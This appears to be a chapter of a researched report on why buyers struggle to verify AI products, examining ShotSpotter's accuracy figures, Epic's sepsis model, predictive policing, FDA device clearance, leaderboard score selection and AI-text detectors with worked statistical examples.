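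Evolv kept growing after the settlement. Evolv (2026) reported revenue of $145.9 million for 2025, 40% more than the year before, and over 1,200 customers. In the second quarter of 2026, it added 70 customers, and its revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier. Some of this revenue came from contracts signed before the settlement. The company has gained another form of official approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has designated Evolv's bag scanner an anti-terrorism technology, a status that Evolv Express already had. An official who buys either product can point to the designation if something goes wrong.

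Buyers do sometimes give up on a product. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a different AI weapons detector, made by a start-up called CurvePoint. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the school switched the detector off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Staff could see these errors themselves, and a school that is helping to train a product can drop it without admitting it bought the wrong one.

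### Tests the buyer could have run

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, had all the data they needed to test their crime prediction software. Its maker, Geolitica (formerly PredPol), sent them about 80 predictions a day, each for a particular place, shift and type of crime, and the department had its own crime reports. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) matched the predictions to the reports and counted the hits, using published code that does little more than this.

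Of 23,631 predictions from 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The journalists left out places that officers had visited, in case the officers had deterred a crime, but including those places made no significant difference.

These figures do not prove that the software was worse than guessing. Few places have a robbery in any one shift, so random picks might have done even worse. Victims also fail to report many crimes, which makes the success rate look lower than it was. A fairer test would compare the software with a simple map of past crimes, which the department could also have made. But officers had little use for 80 predictions a day if nearly all of them were wrong.

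Plainfield's contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. One interviewee in Johnson and colleagues' study said his city had little oversight of purchases below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars, so a contract of this size could pass without review in some places. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not think the department had used the software often, "if at all," and said this was why the department dropped it. People have few complaints about a product they don't use, so there is little pressure to test it.

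Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said a robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location. Guarino was not familiar with the incident. With 80 predictions a day, even very weak software will occasionally have a striking success, and a department that chose software based on anecdotes might have heard only about the robbery. Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023, and another company, SoundThinking, took over its customers.

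Hospitals test the products they use more often. Many use predictive models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of American hospitals to find out how many had checked these models on local data. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, hospitals that had less money or expertise, or that relied on outside developers, were less likely to run these checks.

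The more recent *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But the gap between rich and poor hospitals did not close. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a larger group tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Many of the hospitals that do not test may lack the staff to do it, whatever their managers would gain or lose from the results.

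In 2024, 82% of hospitals tested at least a few of their models for accuracy. Another 15% answered "don't know," leaving about 3% that said they had tested none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, a doctor using it is unlikely to know either. Three quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluation. Chang and colleagues compare this to the layers of control in banks, but shared accountability also allows each group to assume that another has done the work.

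The survey probably makes hospitals look more careful than they are, because they reported on their own conduct and only about half of those invited in 2024 took part. Hospitals were asked whether anyone had evaluated the models on their own data, but not who did it, what the results were or whether they stopped using a model that did badly. A test run by the vendor would count, although it would not be independent validation.

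### Do weak products suit failing institutions?

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that flawed AI appeals most to institutions that are already failing. An employer with hundreds of applicants for each job cannot read every application properly, and a school cannot prevent gun violence by itself. A product that promises a quick fix is attractive to them even when the evidence for it is poor. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, exposing one bad product may only send the institution looking for another, because it still has the problem that led to the purchase.

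The hospital figures only partly fit this argument. In 2024, 96% of large hospitals used predictive models, compared with 59% of small ones, so the poorest institutions are not the most likely buyers. But many of these models may work well, and the figures do not show which hospitals buy the weak ones. Evolv also sells to football stadiums and Disney theme parks, which are not failing institutions.

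Some buyers may know that the evidence is thin and have good reasons to buy anyway. After a trial of Evolv scanners in Alexandria, Virginia, the school district surveyed almost 1,900 pupils, parents, staff and other residents. Half agreed that the trial had made schools safer and 27% disagreed, while 47% wanted to keep the scanners and 33% did not. A district could reasonably decide that this reassurance is worth paying for. Scanners might also deter pupils from bringing weapons, as some Utah schools argued, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

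There is some weak evidence for deterrence. In Prince William County, Virginia, the number of weapons other than guns fell by 72% in the first school year with scanners. Without figures from similar schools that had no scanners, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to them. An ordinary metal detector might also deter pupils just as well as an expensive scanner. And reassurance depends on people believing what they have been told about the product. Parents who support a scanner because they think it detects every weapon have not knowingly chosen to pay for reassurance.

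The argument from lower costs has a similar problem. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and time to interview 50, and pays $10,000 for software that scores them no better than chance. The software saves weeks of reading, but drawing 50 names at random would save the same time, cost nothing, and produce equally good candidates. The employer may still prefer the software, because it would be hard to tell 950 applicants that they were rejected at random.

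## What if the output can never be shown to be wrong?

An employer that uses a worthless score to pick 50 of 1,000 applicants will probably never discover the mistake. Patients in Spiegler's market at least hear when a quack's client fails to recover. But buyers of some AI products will never see any evidence that could contradict the output. An unhappy customer then has no failure to point to, and a rival with a better product cannot prove that it is better.

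### Five ways to escape refutation

Sometimes nobody records the true answer. For example, a program may label a pupil's essay as the work of a chatbot, and the pupil may deny it. Unless someone watched the pupil write, the teacher cannot find out whether the label is right, and the vendor never has to count it as an error.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose software predicts that a pupil will drop out, so the school assigns a tutor. If the pupil stays, the vendor can say the warning worked, and if the pupil leaves, it can say the prediction was right. Some predictions help make themselves true. When a lender charges a borrower more because a program rates them as risky, the higher payments make default more likely.

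In other cases, the buyer sees outcomes only for the people the tool let through, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a court detains a defendant who seems likely to miss the trial, the defendant cannot miss it, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only for the calls staff pursue.

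A score may also be impossible to prove wrong because the vendor hasn't said what it predicts. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is wrong if it rains on only 40% of the days with that forecast. But a score of 72 out of 100 for "leadership potential" isn't a prediction unless the vendor says what people who score 72 do more often than people who score 60.

The seller can also redefine success after the results come in. ShotSpotter listens for gunfire and alerts the police. Its website said that it helped to reduce shootings, according to the Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter’s value; ACLU concerned*. *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), published by ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, answers a police reform group's claim that the product does not reduce gun violence. The answer begins "Wrong expectation," but then cites three places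 where assaults fell by 26% to 46% after installation. This lets the company count a fall in violence as a success without counting the lack of one as a failure.

### A useless score that looks accurate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 800 of the applicants would do the job well. A vendor's software gives the applicants random scores, and the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores.

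| | Would do well | Would do badly | Does the employer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| Rejected | 720 | 180 | No |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that 80% of the people its software recommended succeeded, even though 80% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded too. If a rejection counts as a prediction of failure, the software was right about only 260 of the 1,000 applicants.

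The employer would learn little by checking whether the hires with the highest scores did better than the others. Everyone hired came from the top tenth, so their scores are close together, and even a useful score would look weak. Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants. Among the top tenth, the correlation falls to about 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 people. The vendor of a random score can therefore blame a disappointing result on the narrow range of scores.

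*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard statistical corrections for skewed samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. These corrections usually give extra weight to the hired people who most resemble the rejected ones, but an employer that follows the score strictly has hired nobody with a low score, so it has no such people to weight.

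Courts are easier to study because some judges are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on bail cases that courts assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so researchers can see how those defendants behave. The research found that algorithms could outperform some judges, so selective labels can hide a product's merits as well as its faults. Judges may also act on information missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that researchers can then narrow an algorithm's performance to a range, but need further assumptions to settle on one figure.

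### How ShotSpotter reached 97%

ShotSpotter's sensors pick up loud bangs across a neighborhood. Software discards the sounds that are clearly not gunfire and works out where the rest came from by comparing when they reached different sensors. An employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen's 2025 review for the Manhattan Institute think tank, reports that about 170 cities use the system, which costs $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year.

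The company, then also called ShotSpotter, advertised 97% accuracy and said the figure came "directly from police department reporting." It commissioned a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the calculation. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and puts accuracy at 97.69%. When a customer reports a possible error, the company investigates and decides whether it was one. Errors include false alerts, gunfire that the system missed or dismissed, and locations wrong by more than 25 meters. Every other alert counts as correct, including those where officers found nothing and reported no error.

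Suppose a city receives 1,000 gunfire alerts and fireworks caused 400 of them. Officers catch someone with fireworks on five occasions, and the city reports those five errors. If the system missed no gunfire, its published accuracy is 99.5%, although only 60% of the alerts were right. If the city reports no errors, the published accuracy is 100%.

Edgeworth Analytics recognized that customers who rarely report errors could inflate the accuracy figure. When it removed those who reported least, the figure fell by less than one percentage point, which suggests that a few such cities were not distorting the average. This test does not help if officers everywhere usually cannot tell, ten minutes later, whether a bang was a firework or a gun.

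SoundThinking says cities have a reason to report errors, because their fees fall if accuracy drops below 90%. But a city can report only the errors it notices, and New York's contract ignores false alerts altogether. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, gives the contract's formula:

alerts / (alerts + gunfire missed + gunfire wrongly dismissed)

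In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and failed to report 30 known shootings, so it scored 105/135, or 78%, below its 90% target. If it had also sent 165 false alerts, its score would have risen to 270/300, or 90%. The comptroller, Brad Lander, later said that the contract gave the company an incentive to over-report, though this doesn't show that it did.

Critics have also asked for conventional testing. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely skipped the validation and error-rate studies expected of a forensic method. When Campaign Zero made a similar complaint, SoundThinking cited the 97% figure and its 99% customer retention rate, which it said showed "that the system works very well."

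### What officers found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%.

The New York City Comptroller found that police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, or 13%, and classed 47 as unfounded. They could not say what caused the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

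SoundThinking (2024) replied in a letter to Lander that a lack of evidence does not prove that an alert was false. Revolvers do not eject shell casings, some shooters pick up their casings, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company enclosed recordings that it said were obviously gunfire, although police had confirmed none of them as shootings.

The company is right about this, and critics who treat 13% as the system's accuracy are mistaken. But the unconfirmed alerts do not show that the system was right either. The police records are consistent with any accuracy in June from 13%, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were. Even in the best case, 5% of the alerts were false, ten times the 0.5% the company reports across all its customers.

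SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* goes further and argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. A recording is evidence, since other people can listen to it. But the company sends an alert only after its own employee has judged the sound to be gunfire, and the dispute is about how often that judgment is wrong. If the alert proves the shooting, a search of the scene that finds nothing can't show that the alert was wrong.

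The company's claim that 80% to 90% of gunfire goes unreported has a similar weakness. A 2016 Brookings Institution study found that only about 12% of gunfire incidents in Washington led to an emergency call, but it used ShotSpotter data to count the gunfire. Any firework that the system mistook for a gun would therefore look like an unreported shooting. In New York, only 27% of the shootings police confirmed in June 2023 had no matching call. That figure probably understates the unreported share, because calls help police confirm shootings.

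The share of alerts that lead to evidence also depends on how hard officers look. Some departments make a quick check for victims, while others search on foot or use dogs to find casings. VerBruggen reports that police in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found evidence after 43% of alerts and proved only 1% of alerts false.

### Later studies and contracts

Some claims about ShotSpotter can be tested, and it does well on several. VerBruggen concluded that it gets police to shootings sooner and helps them collect more evidence. Most studies found no drop in crime or increase in the share of cases solved, although many had margins of error too wide to rule out a small benefit. *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (2025) found that police in Columbia, South Carolina, detected more shootings and seized more guns after installing gunshot sensors. The seizures are stronger evidence because new sensors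 would be expected to increase detections even if some alerts were false.

Findings on police response times are mixed. The New York City Comptroller found that officers arrived 98 seconds sooner after ShotSpotter alerts than after emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. Public figures had suggested a gap of five minutes. The police replied that the true gap is larger because callers hesitate before they phone. In Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect on response times, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026). Ramjee, who worked on a study of the Detroit system, told Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) that better public data on deaths, solved cases and ambulance times could have made the study more conclusive.

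Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Even the record of results was unclear. BridgeDetroit (2026) found that at a March briefing police had credited ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, but at a May meeting they had credited it with 78.

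Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. Hecke (2026), in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*, describes how each side interpreted what followed. Mayor Brandon Johnson pointed out that homicides and shootings had fallen to their lowest level in 60 years, but violence can fall for many reasons. Hecke's news site, CWB Chicago, found 98 cases in which shooting victims seemed to have waited a long time for help. Of these victims, 61% died, compared with 21% of everyone shot in the city that year. But people too badly hurt to phone for help are more likely both to wait and to die, so the comparison cannot show how many the sensors would have saved. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that voters overwhelmingly backed the technology's return in November 2026. Two weeks later, the council gave officials 30 days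 to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026) in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

Contract decisions have not followed the evidence rates. Winston-Salem, where the rate was 43%, stopped using ShotSpotter. New York's police tried to renew their contract, though their rate was 13% in June 2023. New York City Comptroller Lander declined to register the renewal, but his office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives procedural reasons and says the audit played no part.

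Phoenix uses a rival system called FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the city council voted 8–1 in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on five more years of the system. An internal police evaluation found that response times had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas with sensors. A police commander said crime had fallen there too, but admitted that too many other things had changed to attribute the drop to the sensors.

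### Making the claims testable

The most direct test is to fire guns near the sensors and count the alerts. VerBruggen lists results from four cities, where the share of test shots identified ranged from 70% in St. Louis to over 99% in Charleston. These tests measure missed gunfire but not false alerts. To measure false alerts, testers would also have to set off fireworks and run nail guns without telling the company's reviewers when.

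To find out whether alerts help anyone, a city could randomly choose each week which neighborhoods' alerts reach the police, while the system keeps recording everywhere. It could then compare how many gunshot victims survive, using hospital and morgue records, which include victims whether or not anyone phones for help. SoundThinking dismissed a comparison of this kind in New York as "an unachievable feat," partly because most shootings produce no emergency call to compare with an alert, but a comparison of survival doesn't need those calls. A more serious objection is that withholding an alert might leave someone to bleed to death. Cities that install sensors in stages, as New York did, could instead randomize the order in which neighborhoods get them. Because gunshot victims are few, a trial might need several cities or several years. Tests for rare harms from frontier models face a similar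 difficulty.

A hiring score is easier to test. The employer can have the vendor score every applicant, seal the scores, hire without them, and compare the scores with the hires' performance a year later. Or it can use the scores but also hire some low scorers at random. In the earlier example, about 40 of 50 such hires would do well, the same rate as among the recommended applicants, which would show that the score is useless. Writing down in advance what would count as failure also stops the vendor from redefining success later.

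Buyers seldom ask for such tests. A trial costs money and takes staff time, and the official who chose the product may have to explain a bad result. The New York City Comptroller urged the police to evaluate ShotSpotter properly before renewing the contract. With almost six months left, the police answered that a proper evaluation was "not feasible" in time and that losing the system could endanger the public.

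Sellers may also resist such tests. Jennifer Doleac, an economist who co-wrote the Brookings study, told Voice of San Diego that ShotSpotter had resisted attempts by her and others to evaluate its effects rigorously. She believed the company had found that cities would sign contracts without such evidence, according to a quote on the wiki site doc.surf.

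## Why do vendors' own accuracy figures mislead buyers?

A hospital can check a sepsis model more easily than a city can check gunshot alerts, because doctors usually know by the end of a patient's stay whether the patient had sepsis. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, yet outside researchers did not publish what they called the first independent test until 2021. Before then, a hospital that had not tested the model itself had little evidence of its accuracy except figures from Epic and some of Epic's customers.

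### Epic's figure and Michigan's

Epic's sepsis prediction model uses a patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

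Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays (about 7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, it flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of the other patients (specificity). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

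That 12% follows from the other three figures. Of 1,000 patients, 70 develop sepsis and the model flags 33% of them, about 23. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 930, about 158. So 23 of 181 alerts are right, or roughly 13%. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The exact counts, 843 correct alerts out of 6,971, give 12.1%, and rounding explains the difference. The base rate, meaning how common sepsis is among the patients, matters as much as the quality of the model:

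| Patients who have the condition | Alerts that are right, with Michigan's figures | Alerts that are right, with 90% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 16% |
| 7% | 13% | 40% |
| 30% | 45% | 79% |
| 50% | 66% | 90% |

A vendor that tests a good model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can truthfully report that 90% of the model's alerts were right. A hospital where 2% of patients have the condition will find that 84% of the same model's alerts are wrong.

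Other measures look good because most patients don't have sepsis. At Michigan, 95% of the patients without an alert were free of sepsis, but so were 93% of all patients. A program that never raised an alert would have classified 93% of patients correctly, compared with about 80% for Epic's model.

### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had picked a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

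The company's better argument was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. These patients, one in every 38 the model flagged, had not received antibiotics in time. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one of them takes about three hours, and a hospital might well accept that for such a deadly condition. But the hospital needs these counts to decide, and cannot work them out from an AUROC.

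In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized." A model can predict billing codes, a convenient substitute for a diagnosis, well without helping doctors find the cases they miss.

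Epic had also developed the model on patients from only three health care organizations. A model can learn patterns specific to the hospitals that supplied its data, such as which tests their doctors order, and testing it on more patients from the same hospitals will not expose this. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital's patients can also change. When Covid-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

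### When the data contain the answer

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterward tells the doctor nothing new. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain part of the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan. They evaluated the model three times, using fewer of its later predictions each time:

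| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors also began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so by the strictest count an alert was about as informative as picking a patient at random.

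Readers can easily misunderstand an AUROC. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported the 0.87 from the same results as meaning that the model "correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time." The model actually flagged 79% of the patients with sepsis, and 84% of its alerts were wrong.

The strictest count may slightly understate the model's accuracy. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours of admission. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, so many of them had more chances to get a high score.

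Epic replied that other organizations had found real benefits, including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that this figure comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and used billing codes to identify sepsis. Staff alerted to watch for sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die one year. The next year, the hospital again has 100 such patients and 20 deaths, but staff also record 75 mild cases, including one death. The odds of death fall by 45%, even though care hasn't improved.

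### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The result barely changed when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis. The original model did worse at all four systems, with an AUROC from 0.65 to 0.84, though at one system it performed about as well as Epic had first advertised.

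Most alerts from the revised model are still false, because sepsis is rare. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% also omits patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of the start of their visit and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, because early scores without a blood count are unreliable. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. No model could have given much warning for patients who became ill that quickly, but a hospital might still take "60% of cases" to include them.

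A model that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 may still alert doctors too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the typical correct alert came less than five hours before the patient met that definition at two of the four health systems. The typical correct alert still came one to seven hours before doctors ordered antibiotics or tests.

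A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the revised model for more than five months without showing its scores to doctors. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. A vendor that tried all three could publish the 0.94 without stating anything false. But fewer patients met that definition, so only about 7% of alerts were correct under it, compared with 11% under the definition that gave 0.89.

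Evaluators can also choose whether to measure accuracy per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analyzed the same 31,951 hospital stays both ways. Using each patient's highest score, as most medical studies do, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each hourly score within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Doctors respond to individual alerts, so the hourly count is closer to their experience. But Tuttle and colleagues tested a version of the model that had not been retrained on local records, and hourly results elsewhere were better. Dutta and colleagues, for example, found an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour period.

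According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organizations were using the revised model by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, but more than 100 still used the original. They were still using the weaker model even though the same company sold a better one.

### What clearance by a regulator adds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize an AI program as a medical device without a clinical study, so a hospital may be wrong to assume that the regulator has checked the vendor's figures. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may never have had a clinical study either.

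*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218, and did not indicate whether there had been one for 180. Only 12 devices had a randomized study. An earlier count in *Nature Medicine*, reported by MedTech Dive, found no clinical validation data for 226 of 521 devices (43%).

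Far fewer companies have tested whether their devices help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials mainly measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers found trials only through links in FDA documents. They found registered trials for three of 1,059 radiology devices, whereas *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that 33 of 717 had been tested prospectively, on new patients rather than old records.

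Not every device needs a trial with thousands of patients. If a program measures the size of a tumor on a scan, comparing its measurements with those of radiologists may be enough. The FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see, but a hospital that wants to know whether a device works can use only the evidence it can read.

Recall rates give some reason to care about that evidence. Based on Windecker and colleagues' counts, companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.5% of the rest. The studies may not explain the gap, since two thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with about a quarter of all devices.

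Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the lack of trials partly on financial incentives. Start-up investors reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without such proof.

### Leaderboards and benchmarks

Developers of general-purpose models often advertise the models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and their positions on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). The votes determine each model's rating, much as wins and losses determine a chess player's.

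*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Choosing the best of several scores can raise a rating by luck alone. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300, and chance typically moves each measured rating by 15 points in either direction. The best copy will score about 1,323 on average. The researchers confirmed this effect by entering copies of the same model on the real leaderboard.

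In their simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of its comparisons with a rival. If chance errors are as small as in the example, most of that gain would have to come from real differences between versions. Choosing the version that users like best is ordinary product development, and customers benefit if they can buy that version. The problem was that some competitors could not do the same, and the public did not know how many versions had been tested to get a score.

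Chatbot Arena could remove luck from its ratings by publishing only those based on votes cast after a company has chosen its version. Companies could still tailor models to the voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. A law firm that wants a model to check contracts may learn little from the preferences of people who asked for jokes or travel plans.

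Even an honest score on a well-run benchmark can mislead buyers if the benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a "medical reasoning" benchmark might consist of exam questions that a model can answer from memory. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles an unusual patient. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and warns that weak links between tasks and what they claim to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy.

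*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. If a reasoning benchmark ranks models almost exactly as a vocabulary test does, but differently from other reasoning benchmarks, a buyer should doubt that the benchmark measures reasoning.

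## When are weak AI products found out?

AI-text detectors best support the claim that markets and the law correct themselves. A teacher cannot find out whether a particular essay came from a chatbot, but anyone can test a detector on text that predates chatbots or text that a chatbot has just written. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers had exposed serious faults in the early detectors. A regulator later acted against one seller, and by 2025 some detectors performed well, but it is harder to tell whether buyers noticed.

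### The early failures

Many early AI-text detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the words of a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). If every word has a one in ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Chatbots favor likely words, so their writing tends to score low, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary.

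*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered their error rate to 12%, while having it simplify the American essays raised theirs to 57%. An honest student could therefore use AI to avoid a false accusation. A student who cheated could also avoid detection by telling ChatGPT to rewrite its own essays in literary language, which cut detection rates from as high as 100% to at most 13%. The samples were small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already an old model.

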